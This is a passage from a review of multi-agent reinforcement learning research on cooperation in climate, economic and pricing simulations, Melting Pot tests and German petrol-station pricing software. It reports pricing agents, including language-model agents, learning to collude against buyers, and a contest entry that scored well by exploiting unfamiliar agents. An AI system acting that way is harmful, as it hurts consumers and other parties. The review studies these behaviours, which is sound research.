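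A dilemma therefore arises only if mitigation is effective enough to help the group but not to repay the company that pays for it. The published proof also covers benefits in later years. It assumes that investors never move their money, that each funds a single company and that nobody has mitigated before.

In the full simulator, the researchers multiplied λ by a factor α, testing α values of 1, 50, 70 and 100. They chose 70 because it produced the clearest differences between selfish agents and agents with a bonus. This moves the simulator far from its original calibration, in which limiting warming to 1.5°C required 2.3 trillion a year in mitigation spending.

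### PPO, summed rewards and Advantage Alignment

At α = 70, the researchers compared PPO with Advantage Alignment, the shaping method that favours helping others after an agent has done well. Advantage Alignment agents ended with the highest total wealth, ahead even of PPO agents with a bonus for mitigation. They also spread capital more evenly across companies. Their final climate risk was about 0.48, the lowest the simulator allows, and they spent the least on mitigation.

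Selfish PPO agents spent more than Advantage Alignment agents, and they spent it erratically over the whole century. This is odd if the problem is free-riding, because selfish agents should then spend too little. Advantage Alignment agents spent only when the risk was peaking, and they shared the cost. Much of their advantage therefore seems to come from better timing and coordination, so the comparison is weaker evidence about whether they overcame a temptation to free-ride.

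Rewarding every agent for the sum of all agents' rewards did not work either. With five companies and three investors, PPO agents trained this way always settled on inferior outcomes. The researchers then varied the number of agents while keeping the initial capital fixed, and ran each method with ten seeds. Summed rewards failed once there were more than two companies and two investors, whereas Advantage Alignment still found a good solution with up to ten agents. They suspect that an agent has trouble detecting its own effect on a total that many others also influence.

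They attribute Advantage Alignment's success to a bias early in training. The critic's estimates lag behind the improving policy, so rewards keep exceeding those estimates and each agent appears to be doing well. The shaping term then favours actions that help others, much as summed rewards would. The bias fades as the critic catches up. But summed rewards failed in the larger groups, so this resemblance cannot fully explain the method's success.

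The methods also differed in how agents shared networks, which may matter as much as shaping. With Advantage Alignment, all the companies shared one network and all the investors shared another, which reduced eight learners to two. The PPO agents had separate networks because sharing made their results worse. Each method therefore used the setup that suited it, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of shaping.

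### Negotiating over the climate

In RICE-N, a simulator of the world's climate and economy, the agents are regions. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes its latest version. Time advances in five-year steps, and regions can negotiate before they choose how much to invest, trade and mitigate. The researchers compared three conditions: no negotiation, bilateral deals, and a climate club whose members agree on a level of mitigation and put tariffs on goods from regions that do less. Both forms of negotiation slowed warming and reduced output slightly.

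What such results imply for selfish learners depends on what happens to a region that breaks a promise. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*. They added a negotiation stage inspired by RICE-N to the simulator from *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In that simulator, agents pay for climate damage, mitigation and protection against damage.

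Their simulation has four identical countries and covers 70 years. Every year, each country proposes deals to the others, accepts or rejects the deals it receives, and then chooses its actions. A deal contains a promise and a request about cutting methane emissions. A country that does less than it agreed to pays a fixed penalty, and the researchers tried four penalty sizes, including zero. Each country has its own PPO network with memory, and γ is 0.999.

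The table shows the range over three runs with medium climate damage. Rewards are negative because they consist of costs, excluding the penalties. In the last row, a fixed rule makes every country do the same amount.

| Penalty | Total reward | Peak warming (°C) | Average methane effort in accepted deals (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54 to 1.56 | Not reported |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47 to 1.48 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
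| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47 | 0.19 to 0.83 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47 to 1.48 | 0 to 0.32 |
| Equal effort, no deals | −87.12 | 1.51 | – |

Without a penalty, the countries did worse than under the equal-effort rule. The shortfall was larger when climate damage was severe, at 8–10% of total costs. Their shares of the mitigation ranged from 13% to 46%. The countries could have punished each other, since they saw each other's emissions and were very patient. But they also knew when the game would end, which weakens the threat of punishment.

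A low penalty raised total reward above the equal-effort level, although countries still broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments. A medium penalty ended the violations. With a high penalty, countries avoided ambitious deals, and total reward fell in some runs. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between enforcement and participation. But peak warming was as low under the high penalty as under the low and medium ones, so the ambition of the accepted deals doesn't fully explain how much countries mitigated.

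Equal effort is also not the best possible outcome, since learners with a low or medium penalty did better. The best total in the table is −85.10, and the worst without a penalty is −89.50. If the policies behind the worst result form an equilibrium, the price of anarchy is at least 89.50/85.10, or about 1.05, which makes the dilemma real but mild. (The worse total is the numerator because the ratio uses costs instead of rewards.)

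### From the AI Economist to large populations

The best-known early simulation of a whole economy is *The AI Economist*, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues published in 2022. Its worker agents gather materials, trade and build houses, while a planner agent sets income taxes to balance productivity against equality. The workers and the planner all learn, so each has to adapt as the others change their behavior. An untrained planner may tax so heavily that workers learn to stop working before they have learned how to earn money. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes first and then phased the taxes in.

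Curry and colleagues (2022) also needed staged training in *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which simulated an economy of 100 worker-consumers, 10 firms and a government. Ordinary multi-agent training found only trivial solutions, but training worked when the researchers gradually phased in learning for each type of agent. As with contracts and opponent shaping, the good outcome depended on an experimenter controlling the order of learning.

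Computing time was the other obstacle. *JaxMARL-BC* (Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues, 2026) reports that training 100 agents in a newer version of the AI Economist's world takes 15 minutes instead of several days.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a later, larger tax simulation by Mi and colleagues, in which a government learns to tax 1,000 households. Under the learned taxes, income per head was four times as high as under a standard formula for optimal taxes, and nineteen times as high as under the 2022 American income tax schedule. No real economy has responded nearly this strongly to a change in tax rates, so these figures probably reflect the simulator more than the effects of taxation.

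### When the target is a competitive market

Many macroeconomic models assume that each household or firm is too small to affect prices. The target is then a competitive equilibrium, in which everyone does as well as possible at current prices and supply equals demand. Learning algorithms don't impose this assumption, so an agent whose actions move prices in the simulator can learn to profit from its influence.

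*From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) demonstrates the problem in a model of the job market. A firm decides how many vacancies to post, and wages rise with market tightness, the number of vacancies per unemployed worker. In competitive equilibrium, tightness is 0.78 and the firm earns 0.168 per period. The researchers trained a single agent that stood in for all firms. Over five runs, its reward levelled off above 0.168, but tightness was only about 0.1. The agent had kept wages down by posting few vacancies, as a monopsonist (the only buyer in a market) would.

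This resembles the price-setting algorithms that earned high profits at their customers' expense, but here the market power came from how the researchers built the simulation. To remove it, Chen and Zhang held tightness fixed while the agent trained, then calculated the tightness that would result if every firm followed the agent's new policy. They repeated the process until the two figures agreed. This approach, called mean-field learning, brought tightness to about 0.78.

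They also multiplied the cost of a vacancy by 1 + r/λ, where r is the interest rate and λ is now the share of jobs that end each period. With their values, this raises the cost by 69%. They argue that a reinforcement learner otherwise ignores the interest it could have earned on the money. But discounting should already take care of this. A vacancy costs c now and brings in q workers next period. If each adds m to profit per period, the firm breaks even when

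c = γqm/(1 − γ(1 − λ)).

Setting γ = 1/(1 + r) gives m = (r + λ)c/q, the condition in the economic model. Chen and Zhang report that firms hired too many workers without the adjustment, but the agent's training may have caused this.

A single learner can represent a whole population without causing this distortion. Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025), in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put learning households into a real business cycle model, a standard account of how changes in productivity affect saving and work. With one household, they recovered the textbook solution. Unlike Chen and Zhang's agent, which received only the profits, that household receives all the wages and all the returns on capital, so it can't gain by pushing one down to raise the other.

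Gabriele and colleagues then used 20 households to imitate the Krusell–Smith model, in which a vast number of households save in case they lose their jobs. A household with a twentieth of all capital has a little market power. If it increases its capital by 10%, the total rises by 0.5% and the return on capital falls by about 0.3%. With 100,000 households, the effect is negligible.

Large populations are now practical to simulate. Montagnani and colleagues trained up to 200,000 households in speed tests and checked the economic results with 200 and with 100,000. All the households share one policy network, which takes each household's own circumstances as input. Because the households don't learn separately, the work doesn't show whether agents that do would arrive at compatible behaviour.

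Neither model was built to test cooperation, and a household that saves sensibly is not cooperating with anyone. Rawat also points out that economists use reinforcement learning both to solve models and to represent how people or firms really learn. A departure from the competitive equilibrium is an error in the first use but may be a finding in the second. A dominant employer, for example, might well behave like Chen and Zhang's first agent.

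### What it means to say that training has converged

Researchers often stop training when rewards or policies stop changing. Rawat describes a method for household models, structural reinforcement learning, that stops when two successive policies differ by less than a set tolerance. But agents may still be able to do better after their policies stop changing. In Calvano and colleagues' pricing simulations, for example, the strategies had stopped changing, but only about half of the runs ended in a Nash equilibrium.

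In one electricity-market simulation, the agents' learned bids led to a different outcome from the computed equilibrium. *Nonconvex Game and Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zonal Ancillary Markets* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Germany and Austria to model power producers that bid to keep the grid stable. Two exact methods computed an equilibrium, while the learning agents reached what the researchers call "a stationary solution". The market operator paid less under the learned bids, so the producers together earned less than in the computed equilibrium. Their profits also varied more. The agents may have reached another equilibrium or none at all.

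Agreement with a known solution is better evidence, but its strength depends on what the researchers compare. Montagnani and colleagues checked that a straight line relates total capital in one period to total capital in the next, as in the Krusell–Smith model. With 200 households, the fit (R²) rose during training from 0.84 to 0.99 in good times and from 0.95 to nearly 1 in bad times. But many reasonable saving rules would produce a nearly straight line, and the fit was already fairly close before training. Their case is stronger because they also compared inequality and spending patterns. Gabriele and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved in general that independent learners converge to the equilibrium of such models.

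A deviation test would fill this gap, ideally by retraining one agent while the others' policies stay frozen. The most an agent can gain by changing its policy in this way is called exploitability, and it is zero in a Nash equilibrium. The test is easiest in the largest economies, where one household cannot move prices, so it faces a fixed environment. With four countries or five companies, the others may react to the deviation, so the retrained agent has to plan for their reactions.

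Rawat's results for one small simulation show why reward cannot replace this test. Agents in a large population try to stay close to the average position while an unseen force pushes them all. Over ten seeds, agents without memory earned more on average than agents with memory (−1,021 versus −1,187), but they were further from equilibrium. They could have gained about 87 by deviating, compared with about 60 for agents with memory.

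The measured gain also depends on how well the search for a better policy works. Exploitability figures that come from a trained challenger are lower bounds, not upper bounds as Rawat describes them, because a poorly trained challenger can miss a profitable deviation but cannot find one that doesn't exist. Curry and colleagues tested for such deviations by retraining one type of agent at a time.

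Moll-Elsborg and colleagues also tested a deviation, but from the equal-effort rule rather than the policies their agents had learned. With medium damage, a country that cut its effort gained 0.09, or 0.4% of its costs, and each of the others lost about as much. This confirms that countries in the game have an incentive to free-ride, but it does not show whether a country could gain by leaving the learned agreements, or whether the others would respond if it did.

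For InvestESG, the equivalent test would let one company retrain while the other four kept their Advantage Alignment policies. If that company could get richer by ceasing to mitigate, the good outcome would last only until someone deployed a more selfish agent. Another reason for caution is that the researchers stopped training after 70 million steps because performance fell when they trained for longer. Their results therefore describe agents near their peak, not agents whose behavior had settled.

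## New partners, people and real markets

In a real market, an agent may face partners it did not train with. A firm's pricing software, for example, may face software from another supplier or a manager who sets prices by hand. Two agents that each cooperate with their own training partner can fail to cooperate with each other, even if neither is trying to exploit the other.

### When two conventions clash

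Suppose two pairs of agents learn the repeated prisoner's dilemma in separate training runs. Both pairs learn to cooperate, to defect after any round in which only one player defected, and to resume cooperating after a spell of mutual defection. The only difference is that the first pair resumes after one round of mutual defection, a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, while the second pair resumes after two rounds in a row.

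When agent A from the first pair plays agent B from the second, they cooperate and earn 3 each until one of them makes a mistake. The table starts with an accidental defection by B.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |
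| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, A returns to cooperation one round before B would. Only one player has defected, so both players' rules make them defect in round 4, and the cycle repeats. A averages 0.5 a round, less than it would get by always defecting. B averages 3, the same as it earned from cooperation, so it can't tell from its rewards that anything has gone wrong.

If each player makes a mistake in 0.5% of rounds, the first pair cooperates in about 98% of rounds and the second in about 97%. A and B cooperate with each other in only about a third of rounds, because they need another mistake at the right moment to escape the cycle.

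Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, the two cooperative fixed points that Bertrand and colleagues analyse, clash in the same way. They differ only after mutual defection, one of the four possible situations, but that difference is enough to trap a mixed pair after its first mistake.

A could end its cycle with B by defecting for one extra round. It will never do so if its policy is frozen, but it may discover this option if it keeps learning. Tests with unfamiliar partners can therefore give very different results depending on whether the agents keep learning.

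### Pricing agents from separate runs

When economists tested trained pricing agents outside their training environment in 2022, collusion consistently broke down and the agents played the one-round equilibrium instead. Collusion became more robust when the researchers restricted the strategies that the algorithms could use, because the agents were then less able to overfit to one rival's habits. Firms might therefore make high prices more durable by agreeing on a simple design for their software. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's later test, pairing agents with new rivals removed 80% of the price margin.

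Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) report in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that separately trained Q-learners that have stopped learning can earn less than they would under competition. According to earlier work they review, high prices can return after roughly 40,000 rounds, or about 14 months if prices change every 15 minutes.

Luo and colleagues then asked whether the owners of such agents would choose settings that lead to collusion. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market and sorted the resulting 1,000 policies by two measures: how much a policy earned with its training partner, and how much it earned against a rival that had worked out the best reply to it. Three groups mattered:

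- **Less colluding:** These policies earned little extra even with their training partners.
- **Colluding:** These did well with their partners, but a best-replying rival could exploit them.
- **Robust colluding:** These did well in both cases, because a rival's best reply was to keep prices high too.

Each owner has ten options, which are to pick a group of policies and a learning rate or to start from a random policy. The researchers drew policies from the chosen groups, excluded pairs that had trained together, and let the remaining pairs play for 10,000 rounds, or about three months. They then looked for equilibria among the owners' choices.

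When both firms had costs of 1, it was an equilibrium for both owners to choose colluding policies with fast learning, and their agents captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. In another equilibrium, which mixed colluding and robust policies, agents captured about 50%. Pairs that had trained together captured more than 80% with little or no further learning. Against a rival drawn at random from the ten options, the best choice captured only 41%.

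High prices did not last when one firm's costs were 1 and the other's 0.8. The lower-cost firm mostly chose a less collusive policy that hardly adapted. Calvano and colleagues had found that collusion survived much larger cost differences, but their agents trained together with identical settings. Collusion also weakened when agents started with pessimistic estimates of what cooperation would earn, and when both firms had costs of 0.8. Luo and colleagues attribute the second effect to a stronger incentive to undercut.

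These equilibria rest on the assumption that owners know each other's costs and choose well among ten options. They also provide little evidence about deterrence. Luo and colleagues found no credible threats among the trained pairs, so an owner who could change the software during the game might prefer not to punish a price cut.

The other two kinds of algorithm they tested behaved differently with strangers. Agents based on the upper confidence bound rule, which favours actions they have rarely tried, colluded with their training partners, but rivals that played the best reply to them could often exploit them. Language-model agents used their record of earlier play, and those with a more collusive history tended to return to high prices even after a rival had exploited them.

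### Melting Pot and its contest

Pricing agents meet one rival at a time, but a test suite called Melting Pot places agents in larger groups. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios, and the suite has since grown to more than 250. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that such tests are needed because researchers may otherwise mistake agents that have overfitted to one another for agents that have learned to cooperate.

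Researchers first train a group of agents, the focal population, in a game such as Clean Up. They then mix some of these agents with a background population that the focal agents have never met, keeping the rules and the map the same. Focal agents are the majority in resident mode, where they have to cope with a few visitors, and the minority in visitor mode, where they have to fit in with the others.

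A population that cooperates through a fixed division of labour can fail this test. Suppose that two of seven agents in Clean Up always clean the river and the other five always eat. If the test picks one of them at random to join a new group, 71% of the time it will pick an agent that never cleans. A population in which everyone does some cleaning is less likely to fail.

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe a competition held in 2023 to see who could train the best such populations. It used four games:

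- **Clean Up**, with seven players.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix**, a grid-world version of the dilemma with eight players.
- **Territory**, in which nine players claim and defend space.
- **Allelopathic Harvest**, a harvesting game with sixteen players.

The organisers trained the background agents with special rewards and combined their skills in short scripts. One agent cleaned the river only while others were cleaning.

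Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios. The final test used 51 scenarios whose background agents the teams could not inspect, with 80 episodes for each entry. The organisers supplied independent PPO learners as a starting point and scaled the scores so that a score above 1 beat the best established method. Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1. Their entries included reinforcement learners with reshaped rewards, learners trained on the group's total reward, and agents that combined imitation with reinforcement learning.

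The winning entry, however, did not learn. Its designers wrote a separate set of rules for each game and refined them based on their scores. The rules could distinguish focal agents from background agents, so the entry could treat its own agents differently from unfamiliar ones.

The scoring made such favouritism worthwhile because it counted only the focal agents' rewards. Suppose two focal agents and one background agent each get 10 from a shared territory worth 30. If the focal agents eliminate the background agent and divide its land, they get 15 each, although total welfare is unchanged. Trivedi and colleagues found almost exactly this behaviour in a recording from the contest. Teams with high scores often left the background agents with low rewards, and the problem was worst among entries with hand-written rules.

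The top two teams excelled in some games but did very badly in others. The winner had the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma among the eight entries the organisers profiled.

The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it called for, such as reciprocity or following a convention. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used these labels and the scores to estimate how likely each entry was to have each skill, and how well it did when a scenario called for none of them. The leading entries stood out mainly in the scenarios without social demands. Some lower-scoring entries did better than the leaders at reciprocity and following conventions.

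The estimates for individual skills are rough. Some labels applied to exactly the same scenarios, so the analysis could not separate those skills and kept only seven of the sixteen labels. But the organisers' recordings support the broader finding that a good score with strangers may reflect skill at the game, or at exploiting strangers, rather than cooperation. The organisers concluded that a future contest should also measure what happens to the background population.

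A successor contest applies the same idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the contest's aim as testing whether agents stay cooperative with unfamiliar partners in new social situations.

### Playing with people

Unlike background agents, human partners adapt during the game and bring their own ideas of fairness. The 120 people in the Clean Up experiment on reputation played only with one another, so their results don't show how people and agents cooperate with each other.

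In 2018, Crandall and colleagues gave a reinforcement learner a way to send messages to its partner. They reported that it cooperated with people in repeated two-player games about as well as people cooperate with each other.

In a market, that kind of success harms buyers. Normann and Sternberg (2021) ran laboratory markets in which an algorithm ran one firm and people ran the others. These markets were significantly more collusive than all-human markets when there were three firms, but not when there were four. Telling participants whether an algorithm was present did not significantly change the result.

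The firm with the algorithm earned significantly less than its human rivals. Prices were higher in three-firm markets that included the algorithm, but most of the benefit went to the other firms. This free-riding gives each firm a reason to hope that a rival adopts the algorithm first.

Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, found a similar imbalance when households let software schedule their appliances. In their simplest example, two households want to run an appliance at the same time of day, which raises the price of electricity, and each has a cost of 500. If one moves to another time, its cost rises to 550, including the inconvenience, and the other's falls to 250. The total falls from 1,000 to 800, but neither household wants to be the one that moves.

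They can share the burden by taking turns, which costs each an average of 400. The household that moves first gains from this arrangement if

(550 + 250γ)/(1 − γ²) < 500/(1 − γ), that is, γ > 0.2.

In the simulations, inconvenience was a larger part of the cost, and taking turns was an equilibrium only when γ exceeded 0.5. At γ = 0.51, populations still mostly ended with everyone using electricity at the same time.

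Perera and colleagues therefore gave the software an extra reward for bearing the cost of moving when both its own costs and everyone else's had fallen. The software can work this out from total demand and prices, without knowing the other household's preferences. With this reward, the simulated populations learned to take turns even at γ = 0.51.

They then let only one of the two populations use the reward. Both populations paid less than when neither used it, so early adopters did not lose out. But when players were impatient, the non-adopters gained more, because the adopters shifted their appliance use more often.

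No people took part, despite the word "human" in the title. The non-adopters were simulated populations in which cheaper strategies spread, so the result concerns the incentives to adopt such software. It does not show whether real households would take turns with the software or resent it.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compared stations' margins before and after they adopted the software.

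Nobody had published a list of adopters, so the researchers had to infer which stations used the software. They looked for abrupt, lasting changes, called structural breaks, in features of each station's pricing that point to software use. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method. Some stations may still have changed their pricing for other reasons, and some adopters may have gone unnoticed.

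A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could also mislead. For example, if stations adopt software because a price war has cut their margins, the software will look less profitable than it is. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a station's headquarters as an instrument, a factor that affects whether the station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. A brand's decision to introduce software across its network is unlikely to depend on conditions around one station. The method would fail if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as its general pricing policy.

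Adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. If it had simply predicted demand better, it should have helped monopoly stations too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. Frick summarises the effect as an increase of almost a third when nearby competitors adopted, with no significant change when a station adopted alone.

The increase took a couple of years to appear. This delay is weak evidence that the software had to learn to keep prices high, because learning took longer in the simulations. Frick reports that these stations changed prices about once an hour, so two years covers roughly 17,500 periods. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed about fifty times as many, and even Frick's faster algorithm trained for the equivalent of almost six years. Frick also notes that collusion between people took a similar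 time to develop in another study, so a two-year delay is not specific to learning by machines.

The main gap is that Assad and colleagues did not observe how the software worked. It may have used reinforcement learning or followed fixed rules. If every station's software promptly matches its rivals' prices, for instance, a price cut wins few customers and prices can stay high without learning. Managers may also have learned over time how to configure the software.

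A shared software supplier is another possible explanation. Clark and Ershov, who helped conduct the petrol-station study, discuss this in a 2023 article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Competitors could coordinate through a company that supplies software to several of them, whether or not their algorithms could have learned to collude without it.

Harrington (2024) proposes a test for a related kind of agreement, in which firms coordinate their decisions to adopt a third party's software. In the model, the adopters' average price rises with the number of adopters if they coordinated, but doesn't change with that number if they adopted independently. The German margins rose only when all the local stations adopted, which looks more like coordinated adoption. But algorithms that were adopted independently and then learned to collude could produce the same pattern, since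 they would need other algorithms to collude with. The test can therefore distinguish coordinated adoption from independent adoption only if learned collusion is ruled out some other way.

### Comparing the tests

The tests differ mainly in how much researchers know about the agents and how closely the partners resemble those in a real market.

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
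|---|---|---|
| Re-matching agents from separate runs | Whether cooperation depends on a convention private to one pair | How agents fare against other algorithms or people |
| Melting Pot | How agents perform among strangers with many kinds of behaviour | Whether a high score comes from cooperation, unless the strangers' rewards count too |
| Laboratory markets with people | How people respond to a known algorithm | Whether firms would adopt it and keep using it |
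| Models of partial adoption | Who gains when only some players adopt | How real people would behave |
| Data from deployed software | Whether prices or margins change in a real market | Which algorithm caused the change, and how |

No study in the table follows one learning algorithm from the simulator into a market. The simulations test known algorithms in an artificial market, and the petrol-station data, which show higher margins in a real one, don't identify the algorithm. To connect them, researchers would need access to the software's code and records, and a deviation test in the field, in which a few stations cut their prices on randomly chosen days. If rivals' software responded in a way that made those cuts unprofitable, and the records showed that it had learned to do so from its own profits, the case for learned collusion would be much stronger than it is from margins alone.
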